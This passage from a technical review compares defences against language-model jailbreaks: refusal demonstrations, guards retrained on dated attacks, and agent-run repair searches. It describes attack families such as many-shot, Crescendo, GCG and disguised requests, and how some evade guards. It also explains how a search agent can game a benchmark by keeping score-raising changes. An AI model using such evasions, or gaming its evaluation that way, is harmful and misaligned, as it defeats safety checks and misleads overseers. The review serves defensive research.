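Ordinary questions could raise the ASR even more. Adding three of them to Qwen-7B-Chat's task prompt raised it from 3.5% to 24.7%, higher than the 21.0% with no defence.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that refusals reinforce the role of a safe assistant, while any added text draws attention away from a task instruction. The second hypothesis has an obvious problem, since both kinds of system prompt come at the beginning and are about the same length, so added text should draw attention away from both. The researchers also used only one wording of each kind, so the difference might come from the wording.

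The harm to task prompts is better supported than the benefit to role prompts. According to the paper, refusals lowered the ASR by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the role prompt and raised it by 8.7 with the task prompt. But the first average excludes the reasoning model, while the second includes it. With all five models included, refusals raised the ASR by 0.9 points with the role prompt too. Across the paper's four datasets, both kinds of example made both prompts slightly worse on average, though results varied widely.

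SCR uses task-based instructions followed by four refusals, the combination that did worst here, yet it lowered the ASR on all three of its models, possibly because its examples resemble the incoming attack. Neither paper compares examples that resemble the attack with examples that don't under both kinds of system prompt, though the experiment would need few resources.

### One refusal at the end

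The position of an example can matter as much as its content. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SafeEnd, a defence that adds one harmful request and its refusal to every prompt. They tested three positions for this added example on Llama-3.1-8B, against a many-shot attack containing 32 harmful examples.

| Position of the refusal | ASR |
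|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Before the attack's examples | 58.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% |
| After the user's final request | 4.2% |

SafeEnd doesn't adapt to new attacks, because its demonstration never changes. But the result suggests an easy change to SCR, which puts its examples before the user's prompt.

The defence also worked on models whose weights the researchers couldn't access. It cut the many-shot ASR from about 10% to between 4% and 4.5% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Crescendo and X-Teaming, two attacks that build up over several messages, the reported ASR was zero on all four models and both lists of requests. Without the defence, one of those figures for GPT-4o had been 100%. It is surprising that all sixteen results were zero, and since the paper relies on automated judges, it would be worth having other researchers repeat the test and people read the answers.

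According to the researchers, each harmful example in a many-shot attack acts like a small training step towards compliance, and the refusal acts like a larger step back. They support the first claim by tracking a model's internal representation of one harmful request, which moves steadily towards the region where harmless requests lie as the number of harmful examples grows from 1 to 16.

The second half is less convincing. The paper describes the refusal as moving the representation of the request back, but models such as Llama process text from left to right, so later words can't change their representation of earlier ones. Perhaps the model instead follows the last thing it read, a refusal. In that case it should refuse harmless prompts more often, yet the refusal rate on XSTest's near-miss prompts rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

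### An attack unlike anything in the store

Suppose the bookshop uses SCR and has added examples of refused crosswords to its pool. A customer then asks for commentary on an imaginary chess game in which each piece stands for a character and the game ends the way the novel does.

The embedding of this message mostly reflects chess. A new crossword request might have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the nearest stored example, while the chess request has only 0.30. SCR retrieves the four nearest examples however far away they are, so the chatbot's prompt contains four refused crossword requests followed by a question about chess. Nothing in the prompt connects them, so the chatbot gives away the ending.

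To see what this does to the scores, let $h$ be the share of attacks for which the system retrieves relevant examples. Then

$$\text{ASR} = h\,a_{\text{hit}} + (1-h)\,a_{\text{miss}},$$

where $a_{\text{hit}}$ and $a_{\text{miss}}$ are the success rates with and without relevant examples. Suppose these are 5% and 50%. If retrieval works for 98% of new crosswords, the in-distribution ASR is 5.9%. If it works for only 10% of chess requests, their ASR is 45.5%. The benign refusal rate may look perfectly normal in both cases.

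A few examples of a new kind of attack might help a defence where many more examples of familiar attacks won't. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors for models that read both images and text. The detectors failed on a new multi-turn attack when they had no examples of it, but improved dramatically with five to ten.

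The ASR can also be high even when the model already has the right examples. For Skeleton Key on Qwen2.5, $h$ was probably close to 1 but $a_{\text{hit}}$ was about 33%, so storing more examples would do little. A tester should therefore publish $h$ and both success rates as well as the overall ASR.

A second kind of check can catch some retrieval failures. *GuardrailAgent* used a model to reword 1,440 attacks so that they were less similar to the stored prompts. Of these, 232 got past the prompt store, but a second store, which holds descriptions of attack strategies, caught 184 of them. Only 20 of the reworded attacks (1.4%) got a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the originals, perhaps because the rewording made them less effective. An attacker who kept only the rewordings that still worked would do better. The descriptions still fit reworded attacks because the strategy is unchanged,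 but a new strategy might be missing from both stores.

### Choosing between memory and retraining

Chen and colleagues claim that SCR is more robust than rapid response by fine-tuning, but they report no comparison under the same conditions. They also object that repeatedly fine-tuning a language model takes a lot of compute and can cause forgetting. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate guard. This takes less compute, and one guard can protect several models at once, but a guard can forget too.

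Under the same conditions, Peng and colleagues' retrained guard beat their few-shot guard on both ASR and refusals. That favours retraining, though only the retrained guard had a calibrated threshold.

In the SafeEnd experiments, the prompt performed better than MTSA and MUSE, two methods that retrain the protected model on multi-turn conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) in this table is an average over four attacks and two lists of requests.

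| Defence | ASR | Wrong refusals on XSTest | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 9.0% | – |
| MTSA | 33.3% | Not reported | 5.5 hours |
| MUSE | 30.3% | 28.0% | 4.2 hours |
| SafeEnd | 2.3% | 9.2% | None |

None of these defences learned from a few examples of the attacks in the test, so the table is weak evidence about which way of adapting is better. The paper's figures also need checking, because its main results give a many-shot attack success rate of 39.5% on an undefended Qwen2.5 with 32 harmful examples, but in a separate test the rate is 22.0% with 32 examples and reaches 39.5% only with 256.

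The only direct comparison of repairs based on observed examples favours retraining, though it used models from 2024 or earlier. A memory can start working within minutes, but it adds cost and delay to every message. Retraining takes longer and then adds almost nothing to either if the operator already runs a guard. A small service that needs to stop a new jailbreak today might prefer the memory, while a very busy one would probably want to retrain soon.

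An operator can also do both, storing new reports immediately and retraining the guard on them overnight. The next day, they can test the retrained guard with and without the stored entries. If the ASR is no higher without them, the operator can delete them and stop running the retrieval.

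## Testing defences on attacks that arrive over time

Operators have to store new examples, or retrain on them, each time a new jailbreak appears. RapidResponseBench measures only one round, in which the defender sees all six strategies together, makes one repair and is tested once. An operator who repairs a system every week for a year will run into problems that one round can't reveal.

### What a single round misses

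Prompts change over time, which researchers call drift. Attackers abandon jailbreaks that stop working and switch to others. Ordinary users' prompts change too. If the bookshop starts publishing a monthly crossword, customers will ask the chatbot about it. Anna's guard will then block many customers in autumn, even though it blocked hardly any in spring and nobody has changed it.

A new repair can also undo an earlier one. If Anna retrains her guard on limerick attacks, it may start allowing crossword attacks again. A tester can detect this forgetting only by rerunning the older attacks.

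Errors can also build up in the training data. People can't label every prompt on a busy service, so some operators let the guard label the prompts it will next be trained on. Suppose 100 limericks asking for endings arrive in one week and the guard catches 30. It wrongly labels the other 70 as harmless, so the next version, trained on those labels, will probably catch even fewer. If the guard had caught 90, most of the labels would have been right and the next version would probably have improved. Self-labelling can therefore work if attacks change in small steps, for example from crosswords to rhyming crosswords to limericks, because the guard still recognises most of them at each step.

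### Training on the past and testing on what comes next

To measure these effects, the tester sorts the prompts by date and trains the guard on those from the first period. For each later period, the tester scores the guard on the new prompts, then adds them to the training data and updates the guard. The scoring has to come before the update, or the guard would be tested on prompts it had already learned from.

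The tester should also set the guard's threshold using only earlier harmless prompts, because an operator has to choose it before next week's prompts arrive. The tester should then report how many harmless prompts the guard blocks in the next period. If harmless use has changed since then, that number may be well above the target.

A tester who keeps every version of the guard can also test each version on every attack. In the notation used earlier for forgetting, $a_{k,t}$ is the attack success rate (ASR) of attack $k$ after repair $t$.

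| Scores | What they measure |
|---|---|
| $t < k$ | Protection against attacks the guard hasn't learned from yet |
| $t = k$ | How well the guard learned the attack it was just shown |
| $t > k$ | How much of that protection survives later repairs |

A good result in one row says little about the others, and researchers often report only one or two of them.

### Ten months of jailbreaks from 2023

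*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers made these prompts by combining only 74 reusable texts with thousands of different harmful requests. They used 188 archived copies of the site to work out how popular each jailbreak was on each day, then simulated ten attacks a day. On average, half the simulated attackers are newcomers, who tend to choose popular jailbreaks, and the rest are experienced users, who prefer whatever is gaining votes fastest.

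The other 900 or so come mostly from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training a guard. Piet and colleagues kept about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks. Most of the rejected prompts were stories written to get one particular kind of explicit content, and they couldn't be reused for other requests. Others were plain harmful requests, harmless prompts, or notes explaining how to use a jailbreak.

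The harmless prompts come from WildChat, which also contains some jailbreaks. To find them, the researchers had a model answer every prompt, and then they read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the collection. The researchers wanted to test guards at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so if they had left the jailbreaks in, a guard that correctly blocked all 54 would have appeared to have a false-positive rate almost three times that limit.

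The benchmark covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that work for many different requests. It also assumes that attackers don't study the guard.

### A guard that labels its own training data

Piet and colleagues trained a guard based on Llama-3.2-3B on the first month, using human labels. Without updates, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on all the prompts so far, using labels from the guard's previous version for prompts after the first month.

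At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the guard without updates missed 4.2% of jailbreaks on average, and the self-labelling guard missed 0.3%. There were about 3,500 jailbreaks in those nine months, so the first guard missed roughly 150 and the second missed roughly ten. Retraining with correct labels also gave a miss rate of 0.3%, so human labelling after the first month would have made no measurable difference.

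This worked only because the guard was already good when it began labelling. In other runs, the researchers gave it one week of human labels instead of a month, or retrained it less often. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | No updates | Guard's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
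| One week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

When the guard started with only one week of human labels, self-labelling was worse than leaving it unchanged, and it got worse as the gaps between updates grew. The result also depends on the false-positive rate. At 0.3%, weekly self-labelling cut the same guard's misses from 4.5% to 2.7%. The researchers ran most of these variations only once, so small differences may be noise.

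Two attempts to save computing power also failed. When the guard retrained only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about, its miss rate at the 1% operating point rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, as expected, since those are the prompts it is most likely to mislabel. A model about a third of the size missed 5.4% when trained on its own labels but only 0.3% when trained on correct ones, so it could learn the task well enough but couldn't produce good labels for itself.

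The 0.3% miss rate is weaker evidence about new attacks, because each JailbreakChat text appears about 40 times on average and the guard has usually trained on earlier copies before it classifies later ones. If it missed a text on its first appearance and caught the next 39 copies, its miss rate on that text would be only 2.5%. A tester who wants to know how the guard handles new jailbreaks should separately report the miss rate for each text's first week.

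Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelling guard on AutoDAN and GCG, two attacks unlike anything in the benchmark. Both use automated search, and GCG produces text that looks like gibberish. Counting only the prompts that got a harmful answer, the guard caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's. Had these attacks arrived in the weekly data, the guard would have labelled about nine in ten of them as harmless, and its successor would have been trained on those labels.

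### Noticing an attack that nobody has labelled

For attacks like these, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring, which checks what a prompt does instead of what it looks like. It examines only prompts whose answers a moderation tool has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and gives the results to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a reusable jailbreak.

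Requiring several kinds of harm rules out two common false alarms. In the first, the small model keeps answering the original request instead of the substituted ones, so every answer contains the same kind of harm. In the second, the original answer was harmful only because the model failed to refuse a plain request, so it should refuse most of the other requests.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the benchmark's jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, which is worse than the self-labelling guard. It did much better than the guard on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts without training on either.

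Active monitoring can start only after a harmful answer, so it suits an operator who can recognise harm only after the fact, which is the situation Peng and colleagues assume. It also depends on the small model being vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as the model it stands in for. The system could miss a jailbreak written in a complicated code that only the larger model can decode. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the guard's training data. That seems wiser than letting it label data unsupervised, given its false-positive rate.

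### Updating on one prompt at a time

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, look for unfamiliar prompts before the model answers. Their guard is based on GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and they trained it on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. It turns each prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and measures how far this is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt:

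$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. A difference counts for less if ordinary prompts often differ in the same way. The guard flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer average exceeds a threshold. In the best-performing version, 99% of the training prompts fall below this threshold.

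This detector found about 95% of 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten attack strategies. The guard had also been trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks to distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones.

The detector's precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.4%. At that rate, if 100 of a million prompts were attacks, as in the earlier example, the detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 34,000 false alarms. An unfamiliar prompt isn't necessarily harmful, so someone still has to decide which of the flagged prompts the guard should learn to block.

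Yang and colleagues skipped that decision in their experiment by updating the guard only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, and labelling all of them as unsafe. Each update used LoRA, the low-compute form of fine-tuning described earlier, on a single prompt. For each strategy, they started again from the original guard, updated it on about 50 prompts one by one, and tested it after each update on 50 others.

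The guard needed a median of two updates, each using one prompt, to reach its best performance. LlamaGuard, updated the same way, needed four. Strategies with a fixed script took as few as two updates, while encoded requests and requests in Zulu took longer. The slowest strategy took 38 updates, or 44 for LlamaGuard. These counts measure how soon each guard reached its own best score, which was lower for some strategies. A guard that levels off at 90% after two updates would therefore look faster than one that reaches 100% after four.

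A guard could learn to block everything if every update trains it to block something. The test for forgetting would help reveal this. After each update, the researchers measured the guard's F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts, of which 314 are safe and 640 unsafe. The score stayed between 85% and 86%, while the larger LlamaGuard ended at a median of 80%.

However, F1 is a lenient measure on this set because most of the prompts are unsafe. If unsafe prompts are the positive class, a guard that blocked all 954 would score

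$$\frac{2\times 640}{2\times 640+314} \approx 80\%.$$

When the researchers fine-tuned the whole guard instead of using LoRA, it scored 80% after each of the ten strategies. They interpret this as forgetting, but a guard that blocks nearly everything would score about the same. The refusal rate on the 314 safe prompts would show which explanation is right.

In a separate run, a single guard learned all ten strategies in sequence and blocked every test attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that it retains what it learned about earlier attacks. But they tested each strategy only with its own round of updates, so they have scores for $t=k$ but none for $t>k$. They could have tested the first nine strategies again after the tenth, using the 500 test prompts they already had.

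### Six rounds in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the later scores as well. It describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has been updating the guard in one of its products since April 2026. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters and checks both prompts and answers.

Two kinds of failure can start an update. One is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security staff find through customer reports, their own testing, research papers and forums. The other is a harmful topic the guard was never trained on. Some of these topics come from customers. To find others, the system looks for conversations that are unusually far from the training data and groups similar ones. Staff review any group with at least 30 members. For both kinds of failure, a person has to confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples with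 a written description.

Three language-model agents do most of the remaining work.

- The generation agent writes about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak technique, it works out the rules of the disguise and applies them to plain requests of both kinds.
- The validation agent checks the labels and the range of topics. It then runs the current guard eight times on each example, keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and keeps only some of the easy ones. Between 50% and 70% of the examples survive.
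- The routing agent retrains the guard from its base model on all the data kept so far. It releases the new version if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and no earlier threat has dropped by more than five points. Otherwise it orders further training or new data, and after a second failure to fix the threat it hands the problem to a person.

Applying the disguise to harmless requests, as Ben did, should make the guard less likely to block every prompt in the new form.

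The paper follows six threats: three jailbreak techniques and three new topics. Its definition of harmful content partly reflects Chinese regulations and includes, for example, false claims about territory. Scores are F1 out of 100.

| Round and threat | Original guard | Just before its round | Just after | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
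| 2. False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3. Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4. Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5. Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6. Requests written as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The difference between the first two columns is how much the guard improved against a threat by learning about others. From the second round on, this gain was 3 to 11 points. The round that covered the threat itself then added 11 to 74 points. The guard therefore became somewhat better at handling new threats, but it still needed examples of each one.

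There was very little forgetting on these six tests. The score on each threat fell by no more than 0.9 points in any later round, probably because every version trains on the data from all earlier rounds.

Scores fell further on other tests. In round four, the score on a public set of moderation examples from OpenAI fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered to 77.0 in the next round. The score on a published classical Chinese attack, which the researchers had reproduced, also fell in round four, from 97.3 to 94.6. The score on Sangfor's own classical Chinese test fell by only 0.3 points, so the company would have missed most of this loss if it had relied on that test alone.

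The release rule could also allow a slow decline, because it compares each version only with the one before. A guard that lost four points on the same threat in each of five rounds would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. That didn't happen here, but comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent it.

Training on role play mainly helped people who use it for harmless purposes, though the F1 scores don't show this. The original guard had an F1 score of 84.1 on role play, catching 97.4% of the harmful prompts but wrongly blocking 66.9% of the harmless ones. After training, it wrongly blocked 1.7% and caught about the same share of attacks.

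The test sets for the three published attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced contain no harmless prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would get an $F_1$ score of 100. Without false positives, recall is $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so the final score of 92.4 on the mathematical attack means that the guard caught about 86% of the attack prompts.

Sangfor's researchers also tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats. Its detector flagged none of the false claims or dangerous advice as unfamiliar, so the guard never updated on them and scored 18.8 and 70.1 respectively. On the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the new examples. Even when the researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on all of these examples, it scored lower than Sangfor's guard. The comparison comes from a competitor, but the failure on false claims is easy to understand, because a false statement in plain language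 looks like any other sentence.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work themselves. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in languages with little training data, in which the models writing the examples weren't proficient enough. These are the company's own figures, and it selected the six threats.

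### An attacker that changes with the guard

*DARWIN* generates its own stream of attacks. Its guard, which starts from Qwen3Guard, faces an automated attacker whose collection of strategies grows from 50 to 200. The attacker disguises prompts from existing datasets and tries to make the current guard misclassify them. The guard then trains on each disguised prompt and its original, both with the original's label. As the guard improves, the attacker has to find strategies that still work against it.

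The attacker disguises harmless training prompts as well as harmful ones, which helps the guard recognise harmless prompts. The full guard accepted 80% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A version trained with undisguised harmless prompts accepted 59%, and a version trained without any harmless prompts accepted 25%. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts than the full guard, so a benchmark that measured only detection would have ranked them higher.

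The guard's 95.0% average detection rate comes from nine existing public benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how well the guard detects new attacks. It still helps separate the effect of the evolving attacker from that of extra training. A guard trained on the same number of examples, but from a fixed set of attacks by the final attacker, averaged 89.6%. A version of Qwen3Guard without this training averaged 84.7%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore seems achievable without training the guard against an attacker that keeps changing.

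A separate experiment does test new attacks, by keeping whole families of them out of training and trying them on successive versions of the guard. The ASR, here the share of harmful prompts that the guard classifies as safe, fell from 54% for the version trained against 50 strategies to 26% for the version trained against 200. It fell only to 49% when the attacker kept the same 50 strategies throughout, so learning from a wider range of attacks clearly helped.

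The researchers also tested guards from each stage against attackers from the other stages. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better than the earlier guards had, which is some evidence against forgetting. However, the order of the attacks depends on the automated attacker and has no dates, so the experiment can show how protection changes as strategies accumulate but not how quickly an operator would have to respond to real attackers.

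### Comparing what counts as new

All four projects report that updating works, but they supply the guard with very different help.

| Test | Who supplies the labels | Examples in one update | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | People for the first month, then the guard | About 90 jailbreaks and 450 harmless prompts a week, plus all earlier ones | Next week's prompts, often from familiar texts |
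| Yang and colleagues | The researchers, who use only known jailbreaks | One jailbreak | An attack strategy the guard hasn't been updated on |
| Ming and colleagues | Staff confirm the threat, and models label and check the generated examples | At least 30 confirmed examples, expanded to about 4,000 | A technique or topic that the current guard handles badly |
| *DARWIN* | The datasets that the original prompts came from | One disguised version of each prompt in the training batch | Attack families kept out of training |

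The number of examples is therefore a poor basis for ranking these methods. Yang and colleagues' guard needs only two jailbreaks for many strategies, but the researchers have already confirmed that both are jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues' guard receives hundreds of prompts a week, but nobody has to read them after the first month. Collecting two confirmed attacks may burden an operator more than collecting a thousand unlabelled prompts, especially if nobody notices the attacks until someone has received harmful answers.

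Self-labelling is the riskiest way to save that effort. It matched human labels on texts that spread gradually through a website, but the same guard missed most prompts from two attacks that looked different. An operator could have people check a small sample each week, including some prompts the guard was confident were harmless, because it may confidently misclassify a new attack. Active monitoring could help choose the rest of the sample.

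A tester could measure the value of human label checks by running the same dated prompts through three copies of one guard. The first would learn from its own labels, the second from correct labels, and the third from its own labels except for 50 prompts a week that people check. The performance gap between the first two is the most that human checking could gain, and the third copy's results would show how much of that gain 50 checks a week can achieve. The prompts should include at least one attack that appears suddenly and looks unlike the earlier ones, since the checks would seem unnecessary if attacks only changed gradually.

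## Letting AI agents search for the best protocol

Sangfor's agents write training data and retrain a guard, but they follow steps that people designed. People also designed the other protocols covered so far, and usually tried only a few versions of each. An AI agent can try hundreds. It proposes a protocol, trains a system with it, and uses the resulting benchmark score to decide what to try next.

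An agent searching for the best protocol uses the benchmark to choose which changes to keep, as well as to measure the final result. This makes the benchmark's weaknesses more serious, because the agent keeps any change that raises the score, even one that stops no jailbreaks outside the test.

An agent can learn about a test without seeing any of its prompts. Suppose Anna, in the bookshop, still has only the crossword conversation, but after each repair a colleague tells her what share of a secret set of requests her guard blocked. The requests are all limericks. Her score stays at 10% when she adds quizzes and then letters to her training data, but rises to 80% when she adds verse. She now knows that verse matters, although nobody has shown her a limerick. Her guard will do well on the secret set, but its score no longer measures how much she could learn from the one crossword conversation.

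Two 2026 projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers use agents in different ways. A3 starts with one unsafe example and writes its own tests. The other project's agents, called automated alignment researchers, start with no example attacks but receive scores from existing benchmarks after every attempt.

### From one unsafe example to a trained model

Zhang and colleagues built A3 (Automated Alignment Agent) to repair a model after a person or an automated audit finds a prompt that makes it behave badly. A3 takes that prompt and the model's answer as input, so it starts in the same position as a defender with a single observed example.

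A language model examines the example and writes a hypothesis about why the prompt worked. Each hypothesis describes a category of prompts that should cause the same failure. A new hypothesis can differ from an existing one by at most two changes, in topic or structure. In the bookshop, the system might go from crosswords that ask for an ending to quizzes that ask for an ending, then to quizzes that ask who the murderer is.

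For each hypothesis, a test-writing tool called Bloom generates 20 harmful prompts. A3 replaces the harmful parts to make 20 similar-looking harmless prompts, then measures how often the target model fails on the harmful prompts and how often it wrongly refuses the harmless ones. The agent that writes the next hypotheses receives these rates and sample prompts so it can focus on the model's weak areas.

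In the experiments, A3 ran ten rounds of this, averaging five or six hypotheses per round, so one example grew into roughly 55 hypotheses and 2,200 prompts. Jailbreak proliferation is meant to produce prompts close to the original attack, but A3 deliberately moves away, a step or two at a time, and tests whether the new prompts still work.

Another agent then divides the data into 70% for training, 20% for validation (comparing different versions of the repair) and 10% for an out-of-distribution test. It reserves whole hypotheses for the out-of-distribution test, such as the most complicated ones or those least like the rest. The training and validation prompts share the remaining hypotheses. If the agent had divided individual prompts at random, the model would have trained on prompts from every hypothesis in the test, and the out-of-distribution score would have measured the same thing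 as the validation score.

The last stage fine-tunes the target model with LoRA. An agent chooses how much weight to give each hypothesis, how to balance harmful and harmless prompts, and how much ordinary training data to mix in. The ordinary data pairs general prompts with the target model's own answers from before the repair, which helps to preserve its other behaviour. The agent also chooses settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After each training run, it reads the results of all the earlier runs and chooses again, 30 times in total.

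After a training run, the model might give harmful help on 3% of harmful prompts but refuse 15% of harmless ones. The agent could then add more harmless prompts from the hypotheses with the most refusals and train again. It looks for the version that refuses the fewest harmless prompts, among those that give harmful help on less than 5% of harmful prompts and lose no more than 1% on capability tests.

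The 1% limit is smaller than the tests can reliably measure. Zhang and colleagues give margins of error of about 2.5 percentage points for the target model's scores on two capability tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so a version that had lost two points could pass by chance and an undamaged one could fail.

### How A3 did on nesting jailbreaks

The researchers tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with three kinds of failure: sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), political bias, and nesting jailbreaks, which combine several simple jailbreak techniques in a single prompt. The jailbreak test also included safe questions in a similar nested form, so a model that refused every nested prompt would do badly.

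For comparison, the researchers repaired the model with a method that doesn't adapt. They used Bloom to generate ten times as many prompts as needed and kept the 10% that drew the worst answers. They then rewrote those answers to be safe and trained the model on the result. The table shows how the repaired model did on the prompts that A3 generated for its own tests.

| Test | Harmful prompts it failed on | Harmless prompts it refused |
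|---|---|---|
| Validation | 19% | 8.3% |
| Out-of-distribution | 12.7% | 0.9% |

The method exceeded the 5% limit on both tests. On validation, it was also far from A3's best combinations of failures and refusals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that A3 did better because it adapts its prompts to the model's weaknesses and keeps adjusting the mix of training data.

The validation comparison is unfair to the other method, though. A3's validation prompts come from the same hypotheses as its training prompts, while the other method trained on prompts that Bloom wrote without those hypotheses. The validation set is therefore in-distribution for A3 but probably not for the other method, which may be why the other method did no worse on the out-of-distribution test than on validation.

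The out-of-distribution test is fairer but small. A tenth of 55 hypotheses gives about 110 harmful prompts, so a 12.7% failure rate would be about 14 failures. A3's own agents wrote those prompts, which are a few changes away from the ones it trained on. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, received a note with each prompt on whether it was harmful and what a good answer would do. This makes judging easier, but a mislabelled prompt then produces a wrong verdict. For example, if A3 removed too little of the harmful content when it wrote a harmless counterpart, a model that sensibly refused would lose marks.

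An independent test would settle much of this, but Zhang and colleagues used outside safety benchmarks only for the other two failures, sycophancy and political bias. The sycophancy repair reduced that behaviour from 68% to 42% on an existing benchmark, and the political bias repair raised a neutrality score from 45.7% to 70.4%. In both cases, what the model learned from A3's generated data carried over to tests made by other people. That is encouraging for jailbreaks, but people who write jailbreaks, unlike people who write sycophancy tests, try to get around repairs.

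A3 was less successful on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers tested it only on sycophancy. The model lost other abilities so easily that the agent filled 85% of the training mix with ordinary data, and the failure rate fell by only a little more than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers add such safety data to a model's general training instead of applying it afterwards. That doesn't help an operator who needs to stop a new jailbreak within a week.

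Another version of A3 leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts 20 examples in the prompt. An agent decides how many of the 20 to take from each hypothesis, tests the result and tries another allocation. On the out-of-distribution test for sycophancy, this version had a failure rate of 35%, compared with 5.3% for the fine-tuned model, and it refused more harmless prompts (2.3% against 1.1%). Retraining also did better in Peng and colleagues' comparison of guards.

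### A team of agents with a leaderboard

The automated alignment researchers had more freedom. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the closed fraction discussed earlier, gave them ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for a training method for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if the scores stopped rising.

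An agent begins each attempt by reading the survey and a leaderboard of all the methods tried so far. It picks an idea and writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so it can't later change its explanation to fit them. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then checks the code. If the code passes, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and submits the model to a separate program for scoring. The scores and code go to a forum where the other agents can build on them.

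The monitor rejects any method that uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model, or has a larger model write training data. Without these rules, Claude could write thousands of careful refusals and the small model would improve by imitating them. But the rules also exclude much of what a real defender would do. For example, the monitor would reject Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned guard because a model nearly nine times its size wrote most of its training attacks.

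For jailbreaks, the target model was Phi-4-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. Three scores guided the search, one for each kind of attack: strings of odd text added to a request, role-play personas, and requests that another model had reworded. The agents knew which benchmarks the attacks came from and how Phi-4-mini had originally scored on them, but they never saw a test prompt. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three closed fractions, so a method had to help against all three kinds of attack to score well.

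The researchers hid a fourth benchmark, StrongREJECT, from the agents. It uses a different family of jailbreaks and a different grading method. They stored its data under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, which is safer than telling them not to look.

### How much the jailbreak search achieved

The agents tried 152 methods for jailbreaks, and the best one closed 67% of the gap to a perfect score. For example, if each of the three kinds of attack had originally succeeded 60% of the time and the method had helped equally against them all, about 20% of attacks would still succeed. That is a large improvement for 30 minutes of training, but few operators would accept it as their only defence. The trained model was also one of the five mentioned earlier that lost 9.5 to 12 percentage points on instruction-following.

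Chen and colleagues describe the jailbreak methods as a group and don't detail the winning one. The methods combine safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. About halfway through the search, the agents mostly switched from training on good answers to preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The median method used about 900 training examples, and methods with more data didn't score noticeably higher.

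The leading method in the search also beat the untrained model on the hidden StrongREJECT benchmark. For further testing, the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods did best on StrongREJECT, so its score there is no longer an independent test. They therefore used another test, Petri, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new disguises for harmful requests and graded the answers. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

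Petri is the closest either project comes to a test on unseen strategies, but its disguises can include role play, which the search had already covered. A stricter test would remove any disguise that resembles one of the three attacks.

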